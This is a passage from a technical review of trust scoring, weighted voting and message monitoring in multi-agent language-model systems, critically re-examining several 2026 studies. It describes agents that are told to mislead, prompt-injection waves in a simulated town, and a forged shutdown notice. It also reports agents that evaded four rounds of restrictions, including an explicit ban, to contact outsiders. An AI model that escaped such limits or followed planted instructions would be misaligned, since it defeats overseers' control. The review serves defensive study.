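When the group fails, the published update can move credibility in the wrong direction if it uses Shapley values. If B had prevailed in the example, so that A and B together earned −1, the values would be 0.5 for A and −1.5 for B. Multiplying them by the reward of −1 would reverse their signs and raise B's credibility. A Shapley value already includes the sign of the reward, so an implementation should not multiply it by the reward.

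The paper's worked examples, which use shares from a judge, don't follow the formula exactly either. They fit only if an equal share (0.2 in a team of five) is subtracted from each agent's share and η is about 0.1. An agent with a share of 0.4 in a failure then loses 2% of its score, and an agent with a share of 0 gains 2%. At a loss of 2% per failure, a score halves after about 34 failures. In both examples, one agent gave the wrong final answer throughout. The judge assigned it an equal share, so its score hardly changed, and in one example that score was already the highest in the team.

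The system uses the scores to combine the agents' answers. It can average the embeddings of the answers, weighted by credibility, and return the answer closest to that average. Alternatively, it can give the answers and scores to a coordinating model. If the agents work in a chain, the system can also use the scores to order them, with the most credible agents first.

The main tests used teams of five agents built on small models, three of which were instructed to introduce subtle errors. Credibility scoring improved accuracy in nearly every test, typically by about 10 percentage points over the same coordinator without scores. For example, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B agents on GSM8K rose from 65% to 75.5%. The results ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51, which is wider than the 6 to 30 points claimed in the paper's text. Both extremes come from open-ended research questions, where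 accuracy depends on a judge's opinion.

Other comparisons are less favourable to credibility scoring. Simple majority voting, which uses no past results, beat it on GSM8K. Agents instructed to mislead sometimes adopted the right answer during the discussion, so three attackers out of five did not always produce a wrong majority. On maths questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, credibility scoring kept accuracy near 31% with one to four attackers, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%, but guessing among the four options would give 25%. On 50 programming tasks, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the scored team solved 16% when linked in a chain and 12% when linked at random.

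### Competence by type of task

Σ-Mem (July 2026) scores peers by type of task without needing a fixed list of types. A central model converts each question into a direction φ, a list of numbers scaled to length one, so that similar questions get similar directions. Each peer has a square table of numbers, M, which starts at zero. After every task, the system receives a known verdict on each peer, c = 1 if it was right and c = −1 if it was wrong, and updates the table:

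M ← γM + η × c × φφᵀ.

The factor γ is below one, so old results gradually lose weight, while η sets the weight of the new result. A peer's score for a new question is φᵀMφ, and higher scores are better.

Suppose maths questions have the direction (1, 0) and document questions (0, 1), with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. A peer gets a maths question right and then a document question wrong. Its score is then 0.9 for maths, −1 for documents, and −0.05 for a question halfway between the two. Apart from fading, a single result can change a score by at most η. The whole table fades after every task, so a peer's maths record weakens even while it answers only document questions. A new peer starts at 0, above any peer with a negative score.

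A second table, G, records how the peers' results relate. For each task, the system subtracts the group's average c from each peer's c, then multiplies the differences for each pair of peers. If peers 1 and 2 are wrong and peer 3 is right, the differences are −2/3, −2/3 and 4/3. The entry for peers 1 and 2 then rises in proportion to 4/9, and the entries that pair each of them with peer 3 fall in proportion to 8/9. The changes are identical if peers 1 and 2 are right and peer 3 is wrong, so G does not distinguish peers that succeed together from those that fail together. If all three are wrong, every difference is zero and the task adds nothing to G. G still improved accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons, by up to 3.1 points.

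In the full version of Σ-Mem, the central model reads each peer's answer and estimates whether to trust it. The system conveys the peer's history by adding a signal computed from M to the model's activations, rather than by giving the model the history as text. The system then combines the estimates with G and selects one peer's answer. Two simpler versions use only M. Routing selects the peer with the highest score before any peer has answered, and weighted voting adds up the scores of the peers that gave each answer.

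Feng and colleagues tested these versions on 2,685 maths, document and programming tasks with the same three peers. To simulate a change in reliability, they took the tasks that the usually strongest peer had answered correctly and another peer had not, and swapped the two answers in 0%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them. Without swaps, routing was right on 65 to 77% of tasks, depending on the central model. Always choosing Gemma was right on 56%, and a Beta estimate with one score per peer and a forgetting factor of 0.9 was right on 51%. With 90% swapped, a single peer was best overall and separate scores had little advantage left. The Beta estimate was then right on 75% of tasks, and routing on 75 to 77%.

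The method did worst at 50% swaps. The full version lowered accuracy for four of the five central models, from 68.9% to 66.0% for the largest, and routing was right on 56 to 58% of tasks. One peer was right on 62.9% of these tasks and the other two on less than 45%, so always choosing that peer would have beaten routing. These figures contradict Feng and colleagues' description of the result as faithful behaviour, which they base on the claim that a history split between two patterns cannot give confident guidance.

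On 17,403 questions from six benchmarks outside the training subjects, weighted voting was right 61% of the time, compared with 59% for an unweighted majority. Nearly all of the gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which accounted for about 310 of the 315 additional right answers with the smallest central model. Gemma was right on 29% of the questions in that benchmark and the other two peers on 11% and 13%, so knowing which peer to trust could help a lot. On MMLU, where the peers' accuracies were closer together, weighting lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

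### Grading every proposal in a debate

MiniRep (September 2026) grades each agent's proposal without using known answers. The grade combines the proposal's support among the other agents with an estimate from a verifier, a small model (1.5 billion parameters) trained to estimate whether an answer is right. The verifier's estimate normally counts for 75% of the grade, so support of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.8 give a grade of 0.75. If support is at least 0.8 and the estimate is lower, the estimate counts for only 64%, which keeps a single low estimate from overriding strong agreement.

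An agent's long-term quality is an average that starts as if the agent had already made 12 proposals with a quality of 0.30:

(12 × 0.30 + sum of qualities) / (12 + number of proposals).

An agent needs 22 perfect proposals to reach a score of 0.75, while the Beta estimate with a flat prior reaches that after two. MiniRep keeps a similar average of the verifier's estimates, which starts at 0.18. It also keeps recent averages that give more weight to new results. The recent quality average falls faster than it rises.

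The agent's weight grows steeply with these averages. Leaving aside penalties for risk and recent decline, it is proportional to

(verifier average + 0.03)⁶ × (quality average + 0.03)³.

An agent that averages 0.8 on both has 12 times the weight of one that averages 0.6. A newcomer to a group whose members average 0.8 would begin with about 1/60,000 of a member's weight. All agents in the experiments started together, so nobody has tested how a newcomer would fare.

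Before each vote, MiniRep adjusts the agents' weights based on the current proposals. A quality score 0.2 above the median multiplies an agent's weight by 1.8, and signs of manipulation reduce it. The system then selects seven of the ten agents, and their weighted votes decide the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. Three of the ten agents were malicious. The tests combined seven attacks with different groups of models and choices of compromised agents, for 112 conditions per dataset. On MATH, a set of competition problems, MiniRep got 66.8% of tasks right when there was no attack, compared with 59.3% for an equal vote. Under attack, it averaged 62.0%, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, a Beta estimate.

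It is unclear how much of this lead comes from reputation, because MiniRep also used the verifier's grades to adjust the current weights, while the alternatives that kept a record received the grades only after each vote. The Beta estimate, which used the grades only as history, was right on 55.3% of the MATH tasks without an attack, four percentage points less than an equal vote. History was more useful under attack on GoEmotions, where agents label the emotions in short comments. The attacks cut the exact-match accuracy of an equal vote from 18.5% to 10.7%, but cut the Beta estimate's accuracy only from 21.5% to 19.6%.

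On the programming tasks of HumanEval Pro, MiniRep led by only 0.2 points under attack (78.2% against 77.9%), and without an attack it trailed an equal vote by almost two points. The selection rule gives more weight to passing the public examples than to everything else combined, so reputation matters mostly when programs do equally well on those examples.

The main experiments included no debate rounds, so each agent submitted one answer without seeing the other agents' answers. The 112 conditions reused the same 100 tasks, so they are not independent tests. The verifier's training included five of the seven attacks. It did not include the attack that alters a boundary value, and in one condition with that attack, MiniRep answered 69% of MATH tasks correctly, compared with 54% for the best alternative.

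### Weighted votes

A group that has an accuracy estimate for each agent can give the better agents more influence. If there are two possible answers and the agents err independently, the best weight for an agent with accuracy p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Accuracies of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 give weights of 0.41, 0.41 and 2.20. When the first two agents disagree with the third, their votes total 0.81, so the third wins, and it is right in 80% of such cases. The weighted vote is right on 90% of all questions, and an equal vote on 79%.

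The choice of formula can change the result. MiniRep's Beta baseline weights each agent in proportion to its estimated accuracy, which would let the first two agents win by 1.2 to 0.9. But with log-odds weights, an agent with ten right answers out of ten would get an infinite weight if the system used its raw success rate. Using the Beta estimate of 11/12 instead gives a weight of 2.40.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, because independent agents are less likely to choose the same wrong one. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three, every weight rises by ln 3, or 1.10. The third agent still wins, but only by 3.30 to 3.01. This correction also keeps the weight positive for any agent that does better than guessing. Σ-Mem's voting rule lacks this correction, so if all the peers are usually wrong on a type of task, their scores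 are negative, and an answer that two peers share can get a lower total than an answer from one.

### When agents make the same mistakes

These weights assume that agents err independently, but agents that share a base model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Suppose six agents with an accuracy of 0.6 work with one whose accuracy is 0.9. The six weights total 2.43, enough to outvote the better agent's 2.20. If the errors are independent, the six seldom all agree on a wrong answer, and the group is right about 90% of the time. If the six are copies that always give the same answer, they win every vote, and the group is right only 60% of the time. Longer trust records would not reveal the problem, because each copy's estimated accuracy of 0.6 is already correct.

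MiniRep limits the combined weight of agents that share a base model. For m such agents, the limit is the largest weight among them multiplied by

1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1).

Six equal copies then count as 1.22 agents. In the example, the limit reduces their total to 0.49, and the better agent wins. The limit requires identifying which model each agent runs. An operator knows this about its own agents, but an outsider could misreport it. The limit also doesn't correct for mistakes that different models share, for instance because their training data overlaps.

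An operator can look for such links using questions with known answers. Two agents that are each wrong 40% of the time should both be wrong on 16% of questions if their errors are independent. If both are wrong on 35%, the system should count their agreement as little more than one vote. Σ-Mem's table G would miss part of this evidence because it leaves out every question on which all the peers fail.

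## Letting the receiving model judge its peers

A system can show an agent its peers' past answers and let it decide which peers to trust, instead of computing trust by a fixed rule. The agent can then consider details that a count of good and bad results leaves out, such as how hard each question was. However, the agent may misread the history, or read it correctly but fail to act on it.

### Epistemic Context Learning

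*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach with quiz questions. An agent receives a new question, its peers' answers to it, and a history of five earlier questions with each peer's answers. The history doesn't give the correct answers, so the agent has to work out which peers were right.

The first test had two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. After training on maths problems, the small model Qwen 2.5 3B got 64.9% right on its own and 86.5% when it could read its peers' reasoning. To check whether the model was using the peers' track records, the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the final question, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the records should have done far worse, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%. The model was mostly judging the new arguments and ignoring the records. When both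 peers were wrong on the final question, accuracy fell to 48.7%, well below the model's score alone.

Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) makes the model use the history by splitting the task into two steps:

1. The model reads only the history. It writes a profile of its peers that ends with the name of the most trustworthy one.
2. The model receives this profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history, and gives its own answer.

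During training, the model earns a reward of 1 in the first step if it names the reliable peer and 0 otherwise, then a reward in the second step for a correct final answer. When peers showed only their answers, Qwen 2.5 3B got 73.0% right in a single step, 75.7% in two steps with a reward only for the final answer, and 81.1% in two steps with both rewards. Adding the naming reward to the single-step version lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers. It can't do this in ECL, where it names the peer before it sees those answers.

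### How well models recognise a reliable peer

The main tests used four peers and two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In the adversarial version, one peer always gave the right answer and the other three argued confidently for wrong ones, so picking a peer at random would find the reliable one 25% of the time. Because a single model wrote all the arguments, differences in style between models could not reveal which peer was reliable.

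On MMLU-Pro, most models named the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 82 to 87%. On GPQA, DeepSeek V3.2 named it in 85 to 90% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 90 to 92.5% and Gemini 3 Flash in 92.5%, while the small Qwen 3 models did so in 40 to 52.5%. The GPQA test has 40 questions, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

The small models probably did badly because they could not answer the past questions. Getting three of the five right is enough, because the model then agrees with the reliable peer on those three and with any peer that is always wrong on at most two. If it gets only two right, an unreliable peer that shares its three mistakes will look better than the reliable one. This approach is therefore weakest on questions that an agent cannot answer alone, which is where it most needs help. Adding the correct answers to the history would remove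 the problem, but an operator often doesn't have them.

The table shows results for the adversarial version of MMLU-Pro when peers gave only their answers. "Without history" means the model saw the peers' new answers but nothing about their past. In the last column, the peer with the perfect record was wrong on the new question and another peer was right.

| Model | Named the reliable peer | Right without history | Right with ECL | Right with ECL after the swap |
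|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 96.7% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 86.7% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

ECL helped all five models here. Results were less consistent on GPQA, where Qwen 3 4B rose from 47.5% to 67.5% but GPT-5-mini slipped from 87.5% to 85.0%, a difference of one question. In another version, the peers were four different models that answered as well as they could. Gains were generally smaller in this version. The Gemini 3 models gained little and sometimes lost accuracy, probably because the strongest peer was Gemini 3 Flash itself, whose answers gave them little new information.

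Zhou and colleagues also claim that ECL lets Qwen 3 4B outperform a model eight times its size that does not use history. The version that names a peer does so in five of the eight comparisons. They trained the small model for the task but only prompted the large one.

The models did not make full use of what they had recognised. GPT-5-mini named the reliable peer 98.9% of the time. Since that peer was always right, copying the peer it named would have raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.8% to at least 98.9%. But copying would have failed almost every time after the swap, when GPT-5-mini still got 78.9% right by weighing the peer's record against its own reasoning.

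After the swap, every model in the table did worse with history than without it. For Gemini 3 Flash, history added 13.4 points when the trusted peer was right and subtracted 17.7 points when that peer was wrong and another was right. If those are the only two cases, history helps on average when the second makes up less than 13.4/(13.4 + 17.7), or 43%, of questions, though an error on one important question can outweigh many small gains.

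Naming the wrong peer also lowers accuracy. On GPQA, Qwen 3 8B answered 12 of 16 questions correctly when it named the reliable peer and 8 of 24 when it did not. The researchers drew the histories at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from the model naming the right peer mainly on easy questions.

When all four peers were wrong on a GPQA question, Gemini 3 Flash was right 72.5% of the time without history but only 35.0% with ECL. Asking the model to answer separately first, and then showing it that answer beside its peers' answers, raised its accuracy to 55.0%. The same change raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 45.0% to 65.0% and GPT-5-mini's from 72.5% to 80.0%. It did not lower any of the three models' accuracy in the ordinary case, so it seems well worth the extra model call.

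### Choosing whom to consult

In these quizzes, the agent saw every peer's answer. Reading them all takes a lot of computation in a large group, so an agent may have to choose whom to consult. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether remembering which peers had been useful improves the answers.

They gave each of six agents one passage of text. Two agents held the evidence for the question and four held irrelevant passages, but none of them knew who held what. After answering alone, each agent went through three rounds in which it read one peer's latest answer and revised its own. A selection program outside the language model chose the peer. The program learned from a reward based on s, the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one:

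reward = ½ × [(new s − old s) + new s].

The program receives a reward of 0.6 when an agent's score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after a consultation, and 0.4 when the score stays at 0.8. The formula therefore rewards both improving an answer and keeping a good one.

The program learned on 40 questions and then continued on 40 new ones, either keeping its memory or starting afresh. The same two agents held the evidence throughout. The researchers repeated this 12 times for each of two models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B. With memory, the share of consultations that reached another agent with evidence was 4.9 percentage points higher for Qwen and 4.1 higher for Gemma, and both 95% intervals exclude zero.

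The answers did not clearly improve. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average final score changed by −1.26 points for Qwen (95% interval −3.15 to 0.62) and by 0.23 points for Gemma (−0.57 to 1.04). A small benefit is still possible, but the intervals make a gain of much more than one point unlikely.

The change in consultation was small, at about one in twenty choices. The agents also exchanged only answers, so an agent with an irrelevant passage had no evidence to check a better answer against and may not have known to adopt it. The evidence for each question was split between two passages, so even a well-chosen peer held only half of it. Letting agents share their evidence along with their answers might help more than a better choice of peer.

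Chu and colleagues also tested a third model, Qwen3.5 9B, by moving the evidence to different agents after the learning phase. The effect of memory on the final score was 1.38 points lower than when the evidence stayed in place. The interval runs from −3.50 to 0.73, so it is unclear whether outdated memory did any harm.

The selection program follows a rule, so these results do not test a model's own judgment of its peers. The researchers tested that judgment in one comparison in the learning phase, where they showed the language model each peer's record and let it choose whom to read. They measured regret, which compares each choice with the peer that turned out to be most useful, and the selection program did better than the language model for both Qwen and Gemma.

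### Deciding when to check a peer

An agent that knows how reliable a peer is must still decide whether to accept its work, check it or redo it. Suppose the peer is right 90% of the time, and the agent loses 10 points for an uncorrected error and 3 for redoing the work. Accepting the work unchecked loses 1 point on average. With a perfect check, the agent redoes only the 10% of work that is wrong, which loses 0.3 points on average. The check therefore saves 0.7 points and is worth doing if it uses up less than that. If redoing the work lost 12 points, the agent would do better to accept the error, so a check would be worthless because its result could not change what the agent does.

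In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios of this kind, each with three decisions in a row. An early decision can affect both what the agent learns and how well its partner performs later. For example, delegating a task reveals whether the partner can do it, while taking it over does not. The prompt includes the costs and the rules that govern the partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate the best action at every point.

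| Model | Decisions right | All three decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% |

The weaker models often noticed the evidence but responded to it badly. In a separate test, the researchers showed each model 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in the rules behind it. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its decision in all 36 pairs, but it made the best choice for both histories in only 31. In one pair, the cheapest option was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to payment by performance after it failed. Sonnet and Gemini chose payment by performance after the success and a more expensive guaranteed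 contract after the failure. Both models were right to choose more protection after the failure, but they bought more than they needed in both cases.

Models also bought tests they didn't need. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test either of two contributors before deciding whether to replace one of them. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of these scenarios, but Sonnet bought one in 29 of the 32 and Gemini in 26. Together, the models bought 108 needless tests, 61 of which would have been worthless even if free. In one case, a test that cost 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped it, but the other six models bought it.

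On 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. This prevented some mistakes but caused new ones, so an accurate trust score does not guarantee a sensible decision. Sol's results suggest that a strong model can make nearly all of these decisions well when it knows the rules. Real operators seldom know how often a peer fails or how much harm each failure will do, and these scenarios don't test whether a model can estimate either.

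### Trust without agreement

In negotiations, agents have identified a saboteur without making better deals. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) had five agents negotiate over projects with five issues, such as budget and location. Each agent had private preferences and a minimum it should accept. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, so this agent could not block one with its vote alone. Every project allowed at least one deal that met the minimums of all four honest agents.

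The same agents played 20 games in a row, and the researchers ran each condition ten times. Between games, an agent kept only a trust score for each of the others, from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more trust. It updated these scores in one of three ways: it reported its good and bad observations to a program that calculated a Beta estimate, applied a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party cast a decisive vote against a deal, or chose its own criteria.

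All three methods usually gave the saboteur the lowest score. In the main setting, where the honest agents included two tough bargainers, the Beta estimate did so in 89.5 to 95.4% of assessments, compared with 25% by chance. When agents chose their own criteria, the figure was about 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but between 75 and 89% for Grok 4.1 Fast. With the rubric, Grok did better, at more than 95% compared with 74 to 77% for Gemini.

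These scores alone did not produce significantly more deals. The next table gives Grok's agreement rates in a second setting, with one tough bargainer. Without trust scores, the agents reached a deal in 45.5% of games. For the middle column, the researchers gave the scores from the runs without instructions to agents that were told how to use trust when proposing and voting.

| How agents assessed trust | Scores, no instructions | The same scores, with instructions | New scores, with instructions |
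|---|---|---|---|
| Beta estimate | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its trust scores, given the best possible instructions, and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that improves the result sets a lower limit on the gap. For the Beta estimate, the gap is at least 66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 percentage points, or 47% of the games that had failed.

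The instructions may account for part of the gain. With random scores and the same instructions, Grok's agents agreed in 55.5% of games, ten points more than without trust, although that difference could be due to chance. Agreement was 13 points higher with scores based on the agents' own criteria than with random ones, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

Agents distrusted the saboteur and rejected most of its proposals, but they also rejected many acceptable proposals from agents they trusted. Some held out for a better deal. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and assumed that the deal was already lost, so they rejected it too. The deal would have passed with four votes, and it failed because of their own rejection.

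The size of the gap depends on the model and the setting. With two tough bargainers, instructions raised Grok's agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 points for the same scores, and the intervals include zero. Instructions made no clear difference for Gemini. The researchers concentrated on Grok and Gemini because GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, run with reasoning, had less room for improvement. Both already agreed in about 95% of games without trust scores.

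### Warning others and following anyway

The studies so far gave agents a limited set of moves. Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents, instead placed agents in a simulated town with more than 120 tools and let them act for about two weeks. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) identifies the study as Emergence World 2, released in September 2026. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns of ten agents that began in the same state. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several.

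From the fourth day, the researchers sent malicious messages in three waves. The first was anonymous and linked to a page that offered free credits and code for the agents to run. The second did the same but appeared to come from another resident. The third put the instructions in the message itself. The town that ran on Grok 4.3 had already collapsed because its agents had run out of energy, so at most 70 of the original 80 agents faced the attack.

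According to Inc. Russia, agents in all seven remaining towns recognised the threat and warned the others. Some agents still interacted with the malicious content, and several saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack, one agent tried to open the malicious link again. Techno-Science points out that someone checking right after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

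An agent might open a suspicious link to investigate it, so contact doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was following the instructions. Press accounts also omit how many agents ignored their own warnings, and each combination of models ran only once. The study therefore shows that an agent can recognise a threat and still follow the instructions, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens or which models are better.

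On the tenth day, every agent received a forged notice from the town hall that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI systems, including their town. Agents in every town began acting on the claim before anyone checked it, and waiting for them to correct one another was too slow, even where the correction was right. The Gemini town's agents passed a law in response within 78 minutes. In the DeepSeek town, several agents checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town's agents took two days to publish a correction.

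### What to leave to the model

The model is best used for reading and reporting. It can detect behavior that a program cannot easily count, such as a peer breaking a promise or voting against its stated reasons. A program can then turn these reports into a score. In the negotiations, the Beta estimate led to about as many deals as the models' own scoring in 15 of 16 comparisons, and its detection rate varied less between models. A program also keeps the record intact between tasks and applies the same arithmetic every time.

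When an agent has to choose among answers, the system can make three separate calls to the model: one to profile the peers from their history, one to answer the question without seeing the peers' answers, and one to combine the results. The prompt should explain what a trust score means and how to use it in the decision. Operators have to test these instructions on the model they will use, since instructions that helped Grok made no clear difference to Gemini. If the costs and error rates are known, a program should calculate whether a check is worth buying, particularly if the model tends to buy too many.

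The system should not depend on a model's judgment to prevent harmful actions. If an agent reports a malicious address, the surrounding program can block it for every agent and remove it from their memories. The block should be provisional until someone examines the address, because a malicious agent could otherwise use false warnings to cut off useful sources. The program can also verify that a notice attributed to the town hall came from there, and refuse to run code from a message unless a separate check approves it.

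Instructions are a poor substitute for such controls. In the Claude town, the agents decided to contact people outside the simulation. Inc. Russia reports that they kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions, and reached four real people. They stopped only when the researchers closed the channel.

Agents also can't be the only check on one another. When Microsoft tested a network of agents that acted for different people, an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim, and other agents then added convincing but fabricated evidence. An agent that reads such a discussion sees several reliable peers in agreement. To correct that impression, the program has to record where each claim originated and count repetitions as one source.

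## Setting thresholds and acting on a score

The simplest way to act on a trust score is to set a threshold and block any message whose score is on the wrong side of it. The trust management system that He and colleagues built around A-Trust does this with six fault scores per message. Each score has its own threshold, and the system drops the message if any score is too high. It also records these violations for each agent and removes any agent that has too many.

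### Possible responses

Dropping messages and removing agents are the harsher responses. A system can choose from a longer list:

- Deliver the message unchanged.
- Deliver it with a warning. LLM Labeling, a defence described in the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), marks text that comes from another agent.
- Verify or correct it first. Gosmar and Dahl give the example of a claim that the Eiffel Tower is 500 metres tall, which a program can compare with a trusted source and correct to 324 metres.
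- Drop it, or ask the sender to write it again.
- Restrict the agent. Defences listed in *INFA-Guard* (2026) cut some of its links, limit its access to sensitive data or steer it back to its task.
- Remove the agent.

Mistakes generally do more harm when the response is harsher. A needless warning takes up a little of the receiver's context, while a group that removes an honest agent loses all of that agent's later work. The system should therefore require stronger evidence for harsher responses, for instance by adding a warning at a score of 0.5 and dropping the message only at 0.9.

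Removing an agent also cuts off the information that passed through it, which can stop the whole group if the agent was the centre of a star network. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by acting on messages instead. It simulates a message's effect on the group before delivering it. If the result looks abnormal, it blocks a message from outside the group. If an attacker has altered a message between two agents, it deletes the message and asks the sender for a new one. This keeps an honest sender in the group, but a compromised sender can write another bad message, so an operator should limit the number of attempts.

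The choice of response also depends on where the monitor sits. Gosmar and Dahl's sentinel receives copies of messages, so it adds no delay but can't stop a message before delivery. A monitor that can block messages has to hold each one until the message has a score.

### A-Trust's thresholds

He et al. set one threshold for each kind of fault. They computed the rates below on the same dataset they used to choose the thresholds.

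| Fault | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.73 | 99% | 2% |
| Clarity | 0.95 | 98% | 9% |
| Language quality | 0.70 | 95% | 6% |
| Logic | 0.60 | 95% | 9% |
| Bias | 0.35 | 93% | 10% |
| Fact | 0.56 | 91% | 33% |

Each threshold maximises the share of correct decisions minus the share of wrong ones, added up over faulty and other messages. If D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, this objective is

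D + (1 − F) − F − (1 − D) = 2D − 2F.

Maximising it is the same as maximising D − F, which medical researchers call Youden's J and use to set thresholds for diagnostic tests. The formula leaves out the share of messages that are malicious and the harm each kind of error causes.

### When attacks are rare

A-Trust typically catches 85% of malicious messages and flags 8% of harmless ones. If 50 of 1,000 messages are malicious, it catches 42.5 of them on average and blocks 76 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 36% of the 118.5 flagged messages are malicious. At the same rates, that share would be 91% if half of all messages were malicious and 10% if one in a hundred were. A simulation in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, an article on medical tests, shows the same pattern. When a disease is rarer, a positive result is less likely to be correct, even if the test's detection and false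 alarm rates stay the same.

A detector can therefore look much better in tests than in use. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, half the messages were attacks, and 88% of the messages that Gemma flagged were real attacks. If only 5% of messages were attacks, that share would fall to 28% at the same detection and false alarm rates.

The filter in the example is still useful because it reduces the malicious share of delivered messages from 5% to 0.9%. But it also blocks 76 harmless messages, some of which the group may need. He and colleagues claim that their system lowered accuracy by less than 2% when there was no attack. In their results, however, accuracy fell by more than two percentage points in six of twelve settings. The largest drop was on programming tasks in a complete topology, where the error rate rose from 28.7% to 32.8%.

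An operator can include rarity and cost by minimising the expected loss per message:

π × (1 − D) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × F × cost of a false alarm,

where π is the share of messages that are malicious. This gives the same threshold as Youden's J only if a miss costs (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derived this result for medical tests. If half of all messages are malicious, J weighs the two errors equally. At 5%, it treats one miss as being as bad as 19 false alarms.

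At a threshold of 0.60, A-Trust's logic filter catches 95.1% of faulty messages and has a false alarm rate of 8.6%. At 0.70, it catches 90.9% and has a false alarm rate of 6.2%. If 50 of 1,000 messages contain faulty logic, the higher threshold misses about two more of them but raises about 23 fewer false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss does less harm than about 11 false alarms. He et al. conclude that the exact threshold matters little because their objective changes only slightly, from 1.73 to 1.69, but the higher threshold removes more than a quarter of the false alarms.

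Smits accepts J where a positive result leads only to a further examination, since a false alarm then does little harm. By that reasoning, A-Trust's thresholds are better suited to deciding which messages to check than which to drop. He also points out that a rough judgment of which error is worse is enough to start from, without an exact cost ratio.

He and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds would catch subtler attacks but block more harmless messages. Their claim that subtle malicious messages usually have little effect on the group is doubtful, because a change as subtle as one digit in an account number can send a payment to the wrong person.

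### Six filters together

A-Trust drops a message if any of its six filters flags it, so each filter adds its own false alarms. If the filters' errors were independent, a harmless message would pass all six with a probability of

0.98 × 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.91 × 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.46.

The system would then drop 54% of harmless messages. He et al. report that it flagged only 7 to 10% of messages when there was no attack.

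One reason for the gap is that filters often make mistakes on the same messages. Gosmar and Dahl's text patterns wrongly flagged 50 of 500 harmless messages, and Gemma wrongly flagged 57. If their errors had been independent, both would have flagged about six of the same messages, and together they would have flagged 101. They actually had 23 in common and flagged 84 in total. But overlap alone can't explain A-Trust's result, because a set of filters wrongly flags at least as many messages as its worst member, and the factual filter's false alarm rate is 33%.

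The system also sends doubtful factual cases to a verifier, which can clear some of these false alarms. This isn't enough on its own either, because even without the factual filter, the other five filters would flag 31% of harmless messages if their errors were independent, and at least 10% however much their errors overlapped.

The rates in the table also come from a harder test than ordinary traffic. For each filter, He and colleagues count every message without that filter's fault as a "non-violation", even if it has one of the other five. If the factual filter flags an illogical but factually correct message, that counts as a false alarm, although the system is right to drop the message. Suppose the messages without a factual error were divided equally among sound ones and the other five faults. A factual filter that flagged 38% of the faulty messages and 8% of the sound ones would then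 have a false alarm rate of 33%. The paper doesn't give separate rates for sound messages, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

The reported 7 to 10% may also be too low. It covers only tasks that the group solved correctly, so it leaves out cases where dropping a good message led to a wrong answer. On physics questions, the rate rose from 9.6% with one compromised agent to 14.8% with three. He and colleagues don't explain the rise, but honest agents may have repeated some of the attackers' content.

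An operator with six independent filters would have to hold each one's false alarm rate to about 1.4% to keep the combined rate at 8%. It is easier to measure the combined rate on the system's own traffic and adjust the thresholds together.

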